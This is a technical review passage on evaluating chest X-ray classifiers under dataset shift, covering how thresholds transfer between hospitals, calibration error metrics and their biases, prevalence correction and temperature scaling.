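Specificity was also lower on the hospitals' private data than on the public datasets, by 0.15 for a DenseNet from the *TorchXRayVision* library and by 0.13 and 0.09 for the two leading models. The DenseNet was one of the library's "all" models, so part of its gap may be because it was trained on several of the public datasets in the test.

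To test threshold transfer, researchers can set the source threshold to reach a given sensitivity, to maximise F1, or to maximise sensitivity plus specificity (Youden's index). If only prevalence differs between source and target, any fixed threshold keeps its sensitivity and specificity. The threshold that maximises F1 changes, however, because F1 depends on the share of flagged images that are truly positive, which varies with prevalence. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 at the source can therefore be a poor choice at the target.

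Overall accuracy is a bad measure of a classifier's performance, because a model that never flags a finding with 1% prevalence is 99% accurate. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (Mosquera, 2021) reviewed the literature and found that researchers still tended to use metrics dominated by the larger class. Reporting both sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem.

The validation set must also be large enough to choose a threshold. A widely used dataset of children's radiographs has 16 validation images, eight with pneumonia and eight without. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) considers this too few for choosing a threshold. With eight positive images, a threshold can detect seven (88%) or all eight, so it can't be set to a sensitivity of 95%.

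Some studies choose the threshold on the test films, which tends to overstate performance. *CARE-X* (2026), which presents a vision-language model for radiology, measured this effect. The researchers had first chosen and tested thresholds on the same 1,047 films. They then divided the films into three parts, chose thresholds on two and tested them on the third. Sensitivity and specificity changed by at most 0.038 for the four findings they checked, and changed most for the rarest. They left out a fifth task, misplaced tubes and lines, because 38 positives were too few for a stable threshold. The bias was small, but all the films came from the same collection, so the check gives little evidence of how a threshold would perform at another hospital.

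The errors can be much larger there. When the saliency study applied its NIH thresholds to CheXpert, the DenseNet's sensitivity for edema fell from 0.424 to 0.008, although its AUROC for edema was still above 0.82.

### Four datasets in rotation

Rafferty and Rajan carried out the largest test of transferred thresholds on the public datasets. They trained seven convolutional networks on each of MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and tested every network on all four. To limit other differences between the datasets, they used only PA films, split the data by patient and matched six labels: no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and "lung cancer". The last label is loose, covering any lung lesion in two of the datasets and any mass or nodule in the other two. They also discarded some films from the more common classes, so prevalence in the test data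 differs from prevalence at the hospitals. For each finding, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the source's validation data and applied it unchanged to the other datasets.

Averaged over the six labels and the seven networks, AUROC was:

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.858 | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.665 |
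| CheXpert | 0.627 | 0.806 | 0.547 | 0.696 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.616 | 0.512 | 0.904 | 0.821 |
| PadChest | 0.549 | 0.588 | 0.813 | 0.937 |

Networks trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on CheXpert did worst by this measure, barely better than chance. Rafferty and Rajan also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what proportion of flags are correct at each level of sensitivity. By that measure, the networks trained on PadChest lost the most, with all seven dropping by more than 0.5 on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

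Specificity was worse still. The networks had specificities between about 0.55 and 0.88 on data from their own source, but on outside data nearly every combination had a sensitivity above 0.85 and a specificity below 0.45. A ResNet-50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR, so it flagged almost every finding on almost every film. (The paper's running text swaps these two figures.) Its F1 there was 0.286, compared with about 0.26 for a rule that flagged everything.

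A ResNet-101 trained on CheXpert comes closest to the worked example. On PadChest, its AUROC rose from 0.816 to 0.880 and its sensitivity from 0.753 to 0.989, but its specificity fell from 0.564 to 0.100. We would expect this pattern if the new images raised most of the logits. A new threshold could probably have restored much of the lost specificity while keeping sensitivity high. With normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.88, a specificity of 0.564 would allow a sensitivity of about 0.93. No threshold could do the same for the networks trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on CheXpert, because their AUROC was near 0.5, which is chance level.

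A threshold can also fail for part of the source hospital's own population. A DenseNet-161 trained and tested on ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC of 0.938 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.851 for those under 40. At the same thresholds, specificity was 0.724 for the older group and 0.209 for the younger.

Some of the external AUROCs seem too low to be explained by a change of hospital alone. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert share label definitions and labelling software, yet Rafferty and Rajan's networks averaged an AUROC of 0.524 when trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert. Pooch and colleagues got 0.763 for the same transfer. From MIMIC-CXR to ChestX-ray14, Pooch and colleagues got 0.801, while Rafferty and Rajan's networks averaged 0.556. The two studies used different labels and selected different X-rays, but these differences don't obviously explain gaps of more than 0.2. One possible cause is a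 mismatch in image processing between the datasets.

The results also vary a lot between similar networks. When trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, the ResNet-101 scored 0.880 and a ResNeXt-101 scored 0.543, although their scores on CheXpert itself differed by only 0.015. A difference of 0.34 on one pair of datasets is hard to reconcile with Rafferty and Rajan's conclusion that the pair matters more than the choice of network. They used one random seed throughout, so they can't separate the effect of the architecture from chance differences in training.

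The small number of films with pneumothorax adds to the uncertainty. Only 48 of the selected PadChest films had it, and a tenth of the data went into the test split, which would leave about five. The pneumothorax AUROC, which makes up one-sixth of the average, would rely on those five positive films.

Rafferty and Rajan then trained a DenseNet-161 to identify which of the four datasets a film came from. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the network correctly identified at least 99.9% of the films from MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and 89.7% of those from CheXpert. They suggest that it picked up scanner differences, image processing or text printed on the films. This result, like that of Zech and colleagues' hospital-identification network, doesn't show that the disease classifiers used the same clues.

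They also asked two radiologists to check the labels of 120 films from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each label. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and about half of the CheXpert labels. Agreement was lowest for findings such as pneumothorax (20% and 40% on CheXpert) and pneumonia (35% and 15%). At least one radiologist rejected the label for 70 of the CheXpert films, and the written report supported the radiologist in 64 of these. This suggests that the labelling software caused most of the errors, though 20 films per label is a small sample.

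If errors this frequent were random, even a perfect model would average an AUROC of only about 0.75 on CheXpert, by the formula given earlier. Yet five of the seven networks trained on CheXpert scored above 0.81 there. Either the audit overstated the error rate, or the networks had learned to predict some of the labelling software's mistakes. The second explanation would also account for part of the drop in AUROC on other datasets, since reproducing CheXpert's mistakes doesn't raise a network's score on a dataset with different ones.

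### From adults to children

Many studies use external tests to choose between models. For that purpose, the models' ranking matters more than the size of the drop in performance, and a ranking from the source data is useful only if it holds on the new data. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) tested this under a large shift in *From Adults to Children*. They trained eight models on adult films from VinDr-CXR and evaluated them on adults and on PediCXR, a dataset of children's radiographs. Two were ordinary convolutional networks, and six were foundation models, networks already trained on large general, biomedical or radiological image collections. The labels were pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour, other diseases and no finding.

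The researchers adapted each model to the adult films in three ways. They trained only a new final layer, or that layer and the last block of the network, or the whole network. No children's films entered the adaptation. Each cell gives the mean AUROC over three runs, for adults and then for children:

| Model | Final layer only | Final layer and last block | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.923 / 0.792 | 0.924 / 0.798 | 0.932 / 0.788 |
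| MedCLIP | 0.920 / 0.793 | 0.918 / 0.768 | 0.924 / 0.765 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.854 / 0.750 | 0.863 / 0.743 | 0.860 / 0.718 |
| DINOv2 | 0.834 / 0.572 | 0.873 / 0.734 | 0.847 / 0.711 |
| BioViL-T | 0.807 / 0.392 | 0.858 / 0.583 | 0.879 / 0.682 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.776 / 0.561 | 0.814 / 0.631 | 0.884 / 0.664 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.744 / 0.468 | 0.764 / 0.504 | 0.754 / 0.508 |
| CLIP | 0.732 / 0.530 | 0.725 / 0.507 | 0.817 / 0.685 |

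RAD-DINO and MedCLIP took the top two places for both adults and children under all three methods, swapping places once by a margin of 0.001. The order below them was less stable. The rank correlation between the adult and child lists, which is 1 if the order is identical, was 0.81 when only the final layer was trained, 0.93 when the last block was trained as well, and 0.62 when the whole network was trained. With the whole network trained, the DenseNet came third for adults and seventh for children.

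Part of that reshuffling is noise. The standard deviation of the DenseNet's AUROC across the three runs was 0.005 for adults but 0.079 for children. The third- and seventh-ranked models for children were only 0.054 apart, so another three runs could easily produce a different order. Someone could have relied on the adult results to choose between RAD-DINO and CLIP, but not between the DenseNet and BiomedCLIP.

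Every model's AUROC fell by at least 0.10, but the benchmark doesn't show that age caused the loss, because the adults' and children's films came from different datasets and were labelled differently. In the adult training data, a disease counted as present if any of three radiologists had marked it, whereas a single radiologist had labelled each child's film. Inácio and colleagues also warn that some findings had few positive cases among the children. These problems may be related to BioViL-T's average of 0.392, which barely varied between runs. An average that far below 0.5 means that, for at least one finding, the model tended to score films without it higher than films with it. The AUROC for each label would show which findings were affected.

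The study also reports F1 scores at a threshold of 0.5, but these don't test whether a threshold transfers. The researchers hadn't tuned that threshold on adults, and their training procedure gave extra weight to positive cases of rare findings, which raises the predicted probabilities for those findings. With only the final layer trained, the EfficientNet ranked children slightly worse than chance, yet it had a higher F1 (0.205) than the DenseNet (0.154), whose AUROC was 0.561. A fair test would have needed thresholds chosen on the adult validation films, which the researchers already had.

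## Measuring calibration error

A hospital that reads a classifier's output as a probability needs that probability to be accurate, even if the model ranks patients well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predicted the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease for two million British patients, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The model with the lower AUROC was well calibrated, while the other overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using the well-calibrated model and 206 using the other.

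### What calibration requires

Let p̂ be the probability the model gives a film, and let Y be 1 if the film has the finding and 0 if it doesn't. The model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

for every value p that it outputs.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues set out four levels of calibration in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), guidance written for STRATOS, an international group of statisticians. The journal version is *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equals the prevalence. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions are, on average, neither too extreme nor too cautious. Moderate calibration is the definition above. Strong calibration requires the probability to be right for every combination of the model's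 inputs, which the guidance considers practically unachievable.

A model can be moderately calibrated and still give inaccurate probabilities for identifiable groups of patients. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.30 to 100 films, and the finding is present in 25 of the 50 AP films and 5 of the 50 PA films. The overall frequency is 30%, as predicted, but the frequency is 50% among AP films and 10% among PA films. Separate calibration plots for each view, age group or scanner would reveal such errors.

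### The reliability diagram and the ECE formula

A test set rarely has many films with exactly the same predicted probability, so researchers group similar predictions into bins. They then compare each bin's mean prediction with the share of its films that have the finding. Here is an example with 200 radiographs in three bins:

| Mean prediction | Films | Positive | Observed frequency (95% interval) | Gap | Share of films × gap |
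|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 120 | 12 | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.17) | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.40 | 50 | 15 | 0.30 (0.19 to 0.44) | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.75) | 0.30 | 0.045 |

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. In this example, the first point lies above the diagonal because the model underestimates how often the finding occurs in low-risk films. The other two points lie below it because the model overestimates the frequency in those bins. The interval for the middle bin includes 0.40, so that bin's gap from the diagonal could be due to chance.

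The expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of films in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

Here n is the total number of films, nₖ is the number in bin k, p̄ₖ is their mean prediction, and ȳₖ is the observed frequency. The last column of the table adds up to an ECE of 0.10.

ECE is an estimate of the true calibration error, which Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) define in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* as the average of |p̂ − P(Y = 1 | p̂)| over all the patients the model might see. P(Y = 1 | p̂) can't be observed directly, and the bins only approximate it. Roelofs and colleagues therefore prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated".

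ECE also doesn't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 guidance illustrates this with an ovarian cancer model tested on 894 women. Its ECE was 0.091. The calibration plot showed that the model underestimated risk over almost the whole range, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. The guidance recommends the plot as by far the most informative way to assess calibration, especially when drawn as a smooth curve with confidence intervals. It describes ECE as acceptable but not essential.

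Several variants are meant to reduce the dependence on bins. The integrated calibration index replaces each bin's observed frequency with the value of a smooth curve, then averages the absolute gap between that value and the predicted probability over patients. The estimated calibration index averages the squared gap. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) also describes Adaptive ECE, which gives each bin the same number of predictions, and Smooth ECE. Results from the smoothed measures still depend on how strongly the researchers smooth the curve.

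### Two quantities called ECE

The formula above compares the predicted probability of disease with its observed frequency. Many machine-learning papers instead use "ECE" for a measure that compares the model's confidence in its predicted class with its accuracy. If p̂ is above 0.5, the model predicts "present" with confidence p̂. Otherwise, it predicts "absent" with confidence 1 − p̂. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) defines ECE this way for tasks that include separating normal from diseased chest X-rays.

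The two can give different answers for the same predictions:

| Predicted probability | Films | Positive | Chosen answer | Confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | Present | 0.9 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | Absent | 0.9 | 100 |

The predicted probability of disease is 0.10 too high in both rows, so the first kind of ECE is 0.10. But the model's confidence is 0.9 on every film, and it is right on 180 of the 200, or 90%, so the second kind of ECE is 0. The model is overconfident when it chooses "present" and underconfident when it chooses "absent", and these errors cancel because all the films fall in the same confidence bin.

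This cancellation matters in external tests because a model will tend to overestimate the probability of a finding on every film if the finding is rarer at the new hospital, which is the pattern in the table. With bins that mirror each other around 0.5, the confidence version is never larger than the disease version and can be much smaller. The confidence version also assumes a decision threshold of 0.5. A hospital that wants to know the chance of disease needs the disease version, and a paper should state which version it used. Zhang and colleagues describe their metric as ECE with 15 bins, which could mean either.

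### Rare findings

For a rare finding, ECE can be close to zero even if the model is useless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 films show a pneumothorax, and the model gives every film a probability of 0.01. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. A model that gives every film a probability of 0 has an ECE of 0.01.

A model that ranks well can also have a small ECE while giving badly wrong probabilities for the films that matter most. Suppose it gives 20 of the 1,000 films a probability of 0.80, and 8 of them show a pneumothorax. It gives the other 980 a probability of 0.002, and 2 of those show one. The prediction for the 20 high-risk films is twice the true frequency, but they make up only 2% of the total, so the ECE is 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.008. A radiologist who looks mainly at flagged films would see probabilities that are 0.40 too high almost every time. For rare findings, a report should therefore also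 give the predicted and observed numbers of cases among the flagged films, here 16 and 8.

### The number of bins

Changing the bins can change ECE even if the predictions stay the same. In the example with 200 radiographs, merging the bins at 0.05 and 0.40 gives a group of 170 radiographs with 26 predicted positives and 27 actual ones. The underestimate in one bin almost cancels the overestimate in the other, and ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.05. With all 200 radiographs in one bin, it falls to 0.04, the difference between the overall mean prediction and the prevalence.

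Too few bins can therefore hide errors. Even with unlimited data, a binned estimate can be too low, though never too high. With a limited test set, too many bins leave only a few films in each, and chance gaps between predicted and observed rates push ECE up. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grew with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper limits on the bias and found the number of bins that makes those limits smallest.

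Researchers must also choose the bin boundaries. The most common choice is 15 bins of equal width. For a rare finding, most predictions then fall into the first bin, between 0 and 0.067, and the others may be nearly empty. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, bins with equal numbers of predictions gave consistently less biased estimates. Researchers should fix the bins before the test and use the same ones for every model they compare.

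### Why small test sets inflate ECE

Montgomery is the smaller of the two tuberculosis collections that Jaeger, Candemir and colleagues released in *Two public chest X-ray datasets for computer-aided screening of pulmonary diseases* (2014). It has 138 radiographs, 80 from controls and 58 from patients with tuberculosis, according to *Cross Dataset Analysis of Domain Shift in CXR Lung Region Detection*. Dividing them equally among 15 bins puts about nine in each.

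Nine films give a poor estimate of a frequency. If the true probability in a bin of m films is p, the observed frequency differs from p by about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m) on average. With nine films, that difference is 0.13 when p is 0.5 and 0.08 when p is 0.1. These differences occur even if the model is perfectly calibrated, and they can't cancel between bins because ECE uses absolute values.

A perfectly calibrated model with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1 would therefore have an expected ECE of about 0.10 on a test set of Montgomery's size. The badly calibrated model in the example with 200 radiographs had the same ECE. In about one test in 20, the perfectly calibrated model's ECE would exceed 0.14. Using five bins would reduce its expected ECE to about 0.06, and keeping 15 bins but testing on ten times as many radiographs would reduce it to about 0.03.

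Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated the same effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 equal-width bins each time. ECE was systematically well above zero. They also simulated how large a miscalibration had to be for a test to detect it reliably. With fewer than 500 samples, the miscalibration had to exceed 10 percentage points, and detecting one of 2 points required more than 10,000 samples. These figures are only a rough guide for chest X-rays, because the simulations used a version of ECE that squares the gaps, and the detection test assumed evenly spread predictions and one family of calibration curves.

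Researchers can run a similar check on their own model:

1. Keep the model's predicted probabilities for the test films.
2. Give each film a random label, positive with the probability the model predicted.
3. Compute ECE with the bins used in the real test.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and compare the real ECE with the simulated values.

The simulated labels are generated as if the model were perfectly calibrated. If the ECE on the real labels falls well within the simulated range, it gives no evidence of miscalibration, though the test set may be too small to detect any.

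Bootstrapping doesn't remove the upward bias in ECE, because the original sample already contains chance gaps between predictions and outcomes, and resampling adds more noise. In the ovarian cancer study, Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model on the test data, and its ECE fell to 0.017, which was below its own 95% bootstrap interval of 0.019 to 0.050. The intervals of Zhang and colleagues also extend further above the estimate than below it. Their pneumothorax ECE was 0.022, with an interval of 0.018 to 0.035. Bootstrap intervals are still worth reporting because they show how much the result varies, but the true error may be below the lower end.

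Better estimators can reduce the bias. One method estimates the chance component in each bin and subtracts it. Another, proposed by Roelofs and colleagues, increases the number of equal-sized bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. The subtraction method had less bias for perfectly calibrated models, but the rising-bins method did better for realistic, imperfectly calibrated ones. The choice of estimator can also affect which correction method is selected. When Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three correction methods for each of ten non-medical image classifiers, they picked the best method three times with the standard estimator and seven times with their own.

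*V-ECE* (2026), a more recent proposal, splits the data in two. In the version closest to ordinary ECE, researchers use one part to learn whether predictions are too high or too low in each range, then measure the gap in that direction on the other part. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the held-out gaps average zero. A wrong guess about the direction makes the estimate too small, so this method tends to understate miscalibration, whereas ordinary ECE tends to exaggerate it. Splitting a set of 138 films would make wrong guesses common.

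### What to report beside ECE

Several other measures describe errors that a single ECE can't distinguish. The table gives their values for the 200 radiographs:

| Measure | Ideal value | Value in the example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction and observed frequency | Equal | 0.265 and 0.225 | Whether predictions are too high or too low overall |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.41 | The same error, measured in logits |
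| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.51 | Whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.160 | A combined measure of ranking and calibration, without bins |
| Mean confidence on wrong predictions | None | 0.80 | How sure the model was when it was wrong |

Comparing the mean predicted probability with the observed proportion of positive films is the simplest method and needs the least data. The model predicted 53 positive films and there were 45, so the ratio of observed to expected cases is 0.85. A ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates the finding on average. The means can match even if the model overestimates for some patients and underestimates for others, so this comparison can't replace the calibration plot.

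The intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the true labels on the model's logits:

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β × logit(p̂)

The slope, β, is 0.51 in the example, which means the logits are about twice as far apart as they should be, so high predictions are too high and low ones too low. For the intercept, the 2024 guidance fixes β at 1 and fits α alone. This gives −0.41, and a negative value means overestimation. Some papers, including *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, fit α and β together. That changes the intercept in the example to −0.68, so a report should include which method was used.

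A negative calibration intercept means that predictions are too high on average, but the sign is easy to misread. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports an intercept of −1.83 in a test on 160 women, 23 of whom had the disease. The paper interprets this as underestimation and puts the mean prediction below the observed prevalence of about 15%. However, it also reports an ECE of 0.341, and ECE can never exceed the sum of the mean prediction and the prevalence. If the mean prediction were below 15%, the ECE would have to be below 0.30, so the predictions must have been too high on average. The small sample also left the slope very uncertain, with an estimate of 0.56 and an interval from 0.11 to 1.09.

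A change in prevalence isn't enough to predict whether a model's predictions will be too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a coronary disease model that was developed on patients with a disease prevalence of 31% and tested in Innsbruck, where the prevalence was 44%. The higher prevalence alone would have made the predictions too low, but they were too high, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63.

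A slope of 1 doesn't prove good calibration either. Subtracting 2 from every logit of a perfectly calibrated model would leave the slope at 1 but make nearly every probability badly wrong. Stevens and Poppe warn against such misreadings in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, the proceedings of a 2018 symposium. Even with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the calibration curve can bend away from the diagonal.

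Drawing that curve takes more data than estimating the intercept and slope. The 2019 paper suggests at least 200 patients with the finding and 200 without, and says that reporting only the intercept and slope is defensible for smaller datasets. Montgomery, with 58 and 80, is well below that minimum. The same paper advises against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older calibration test, because its P value doesn't show the type or size of the error and the test often misses miscalibration.

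The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score does not require bins, and the true probabilities give the best expected score. In the example, replacing the predictions with the observed frequencies of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 would reduce the score from 0.160 to 0.1425, so miscalibration accounts for only 0.0175 of it. The rest reflects the model's limited ability to separate positive from negative films.

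Brier scores for findings with different prevalences aren't directly comparable. A model that predicts the prevalence for every film has a Brier score of 0.25 if half the films are positive, but about 0.01 if 1% are. The scaled Brier score adjusts for this by dividing the model's Brier score by this baseline and subtracting the result from 1. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is equal to the baseline. The model in the example has a scaled score of 0.08. The pneumothorax model that gave every film a probability of 0.01 would score 0 despite its perfect ECE.

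Mean confidence on wrong predictions matters because a doctor may be slower to question an error if the model appears certain. With a threshold of 0.5, the model in the example makes 39 errors. It misses 12 positive films with confidence 0.95 and 15 with confidence 0.60, and it wrongly flags 12 negative films with confidence 0.90, so its mean confidence on errors is 0.80. Reporting misses and false alarms separately would be more useful, since they harm patients in different ways.

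A model's average confidence on the films it misclassifies can show how confident its errors look to a user, but it doesn't measure calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every film a probability of 0.02 will miss every positive film with confidence 0.98. The average also rises whenever a correction moves all the predictions away from 0.5, because the same films remain wrong and the model becomes more confident about each one. This is why it rose after temperature scaling in all four of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, although ECE hardly changed. The average alone therefore can't show whether a correction improved the probabilities.

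None of these measures shows whether miscalibration leads to worse decisions. For that, the 2024 guidance recommends net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the share of patients correctly flagged:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and t is the probability above which doctors think treatment or further testing is worthwhile. Suppose t is 0.35. The model in the example flags the films it scores at 0.40 and 0.90, which gives 33 true positives, 47 false positives and a net benefit of 0.038. But only 30% of the films scored at 0.40 have the finding, so a calibrated model would not flag them. Its net benefit would be 0.058, about 50% higher, with the same ranking of patients.

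## Finding why calibration failed and correcting it

Testing a model on the target hospital's data can show that its probabilities are wrong without showing why. Researchers need to know the cause before they correct the probabilities, because a correction designed for a change in prevalence can make them worse if the scanner or the labels changed instead.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

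The correction follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in odds. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). For a film x from a hospital where the finding has prevalence π,

odds(Y = 1 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor measures how much more typical the film is of positive cases than of negative ones. In a pure prevalence shift, it is the same at both hospitals, so only the second factor changes. If the prevalence is πₛ at the source and πₜ at the target, then

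target odds = source odds × [πₜ / (1 − πₜ)] / [πₛ / (1 − πₛ)]

Suppose the prevalence is 50% at the source and 10% at the target. The prevalence odds are 1 and 1/9, so the correction divides every film's odds by 9. An output of 0.80 has odds of 4. Dividing by 9 gives odds of 0.44, so the corrected probability is 0.44 / 1.44, or 0.31.

| Output at 50% prevalence | Corrected for 10% prevalence |
|---|---|
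| 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 |

Dividing the odds by 9 is the same as subtracting 2.2 from every logit, so the ranking and AUROC don't change. But if the hospital keeps its threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags fewer films, because a film now needs an original output above 0.90 to exceed the threshold. The workflow in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* therefore estimates the new prevalence first, then recalibrates, and sets the decision rule last.

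The formula assumes that the model was calibrated at the source and that πₛ is the prevalence the model learned. If the developers oversampled positive films during training, πₛ is the prevalence in the oversampled data, not at their hospital.

The target prevalence can be estimated from a labelled sample or, if only the prevalence has changed, from the model's outputs on unlabelled films. Suppose a model outputs only 0.80 or 0.20 and is calibrated at the source hospital, where half the films are positive. It must then give 0.80 to 80% of positive films and 20% of negative ones. At a hospital with 10% prevalence, it gives 0.80 to 26% of all films (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%). Only a prevalence of 10% would produce that share, so the prevalence can be calculated from it. Averaging the outputs instead would give 0.36, a large overestimate. Published methods extend this reasoning to continuous scores.

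### When the images or the labels have changed

At another hospital the prevalence is still 50%, but a new scanner makes the finding harder to see. The same model now gives 0.80 to only 44% of positive films and 8% of negative ones. Again, 26% of all films get 0.80, so the estimate of prevalence is again 10%. The correct probabilities at the two hospitals are very different:

| Model output | Share of films | True frequency, lower prevalence | True frequency, new scanner |
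|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 26% | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 74% | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The prevalence correction reduces ECE from 0.26 to 0 at the first hospital but raises it from 0.14 to 0.40 at the second, and the two hospitals cannot be distinguished from their unlabelled outputs.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, showed the same problem with real films. They trained a pneumonia classifier on PadChest, where about 3% of films were positive and 40% came from a Philips scanner. They then applied an automatic prevalence correction to three resampled test sets. The correction restored calibration when they raised the prevalence to 20%, but made it much worse when they instead raised the share of Philips films to 90%. It also failed when they changed both at once.

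A hospital that knows its prevalence from its records would avoid the mistake in the scanner example, because it would see that the prevalence was still 50%. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) studies this situation, in which the user knows the new prevalence and has unlabelled cases. Knowing the prevalence doesn't guarantee the right correction, because many different adjustments would make the average prediction match a known prevalence of 10%. The odds formula is correct only if positive and negative cases look the same as before. In the coronary study from Innsbruck described earlier, prevalence was higher than at the source but the predictions were already too high, so the formula would have raised them further.

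Annotation shift is harder to detect, because it changes neither the images nor the model's outputs. A looser labelling rule at the target hospital raises the label prevalence mostly by relabelling doubtful films, but correcting for that prevalence would multiply every film's predicted odds by the same factor. In CheXpert, counting uncertain pneumonia labels as positive raises the prevalence from 2.4% to 10.8%. The correction would multiply the odds by about 4.9 and turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.83. The hospital should first decide which definition it wants, because probabilities that are well calibrated for one definition can be poorly calibrated for another.

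With labels from the target hospital, researchers can check directly whether only prevalence has changed. If so, positive films have the same distribution of scores at both hospitals, and so do negative films. If positive films score lower at the target hospital, something other than prevalence has changed. The same radiologists can then read a sample of films from both hospitals, using the same labelling criteria, to find out whether differences in labelling explain the change.

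### Identifying the shift automatically

In the published version of the work on shift identification, Roschewitz and colleagues try to separate prevalence shift from changes in the images without any target labels. Their method compares target films with a labelled reference set from the source:

1. Test whether the model's outputs differ between the two sets, and separately whether general image features differ. If neither does, report no shift.
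2. Estimate the target prevalence from the outputs.
3. Resample the reference set to match that prevalence.
4. Compare the image features again. If the difference has disappeared, report a prevalence shift.
5. If it remains, compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report both kinds of shift. Otherwise, report a change in the images alone.

The image features come from a separate network trained on unlabeled images. The disease classifier's own features are less suitable because training tends to remove information unrelated to the disease, which can include signs of a new scanner. The two tests in step 1 complement each other. On 1,000 PadChest films, the feature test detected every simulated change in scanner or sex ratio but only 65% of prevalence shifts. The combined test detected nearly all the shifts.

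With about 500 target images, the method identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of image changes and 75% of mixed shifts. These averages include mammograms and retinal photographs. On PadChest alone, it identified 77% of mixed scanner and prevalence shifts with 1,000 X-rays, according to the preprint by Roschewitz and colleagues.

These rates come from resampling a dataset to change one or two things at a time or, for the retinal test sets, from varying the mix of three datasets. Moving to another hospital changes much more. Zech and colleagues, and later Rafferty and Rajan, found that networks can recognise a film's dataset almost perfectly, so in an external test the method would probably report a change in the images nearly every time. That would be a good reason not to apply the prevalence correction alone, but it wouldn't show how much of the miscalibration came from prevalence. Step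 2 also relies on the assumption that the method is meant to test, since a new scanner can distort the estimated prevalence. The method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, and it has no category for annotation shift.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling makes all of a model's predictions more cautious or more extreme by dividing its logits by one number, T. For a single finding, the procedure is:

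1. Run the frozen model on labelled films that it did not see in training, and save the logits z.
2. For a trial value of T, compute p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)) for every film.
3. Compute the log loss, −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], which is large when the model gives a low probability to the true answer.
4. Keep the T with the smallest loss, and divide all later logits by it.

Changing T changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the films. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 0.5, so a film with a probability of 0.90 (a logit of 2.2) gets 0.75 with T = 2. If T is below 1, probabilities move away from 0.5, and the same film gets 0.94 with T = 0.8.

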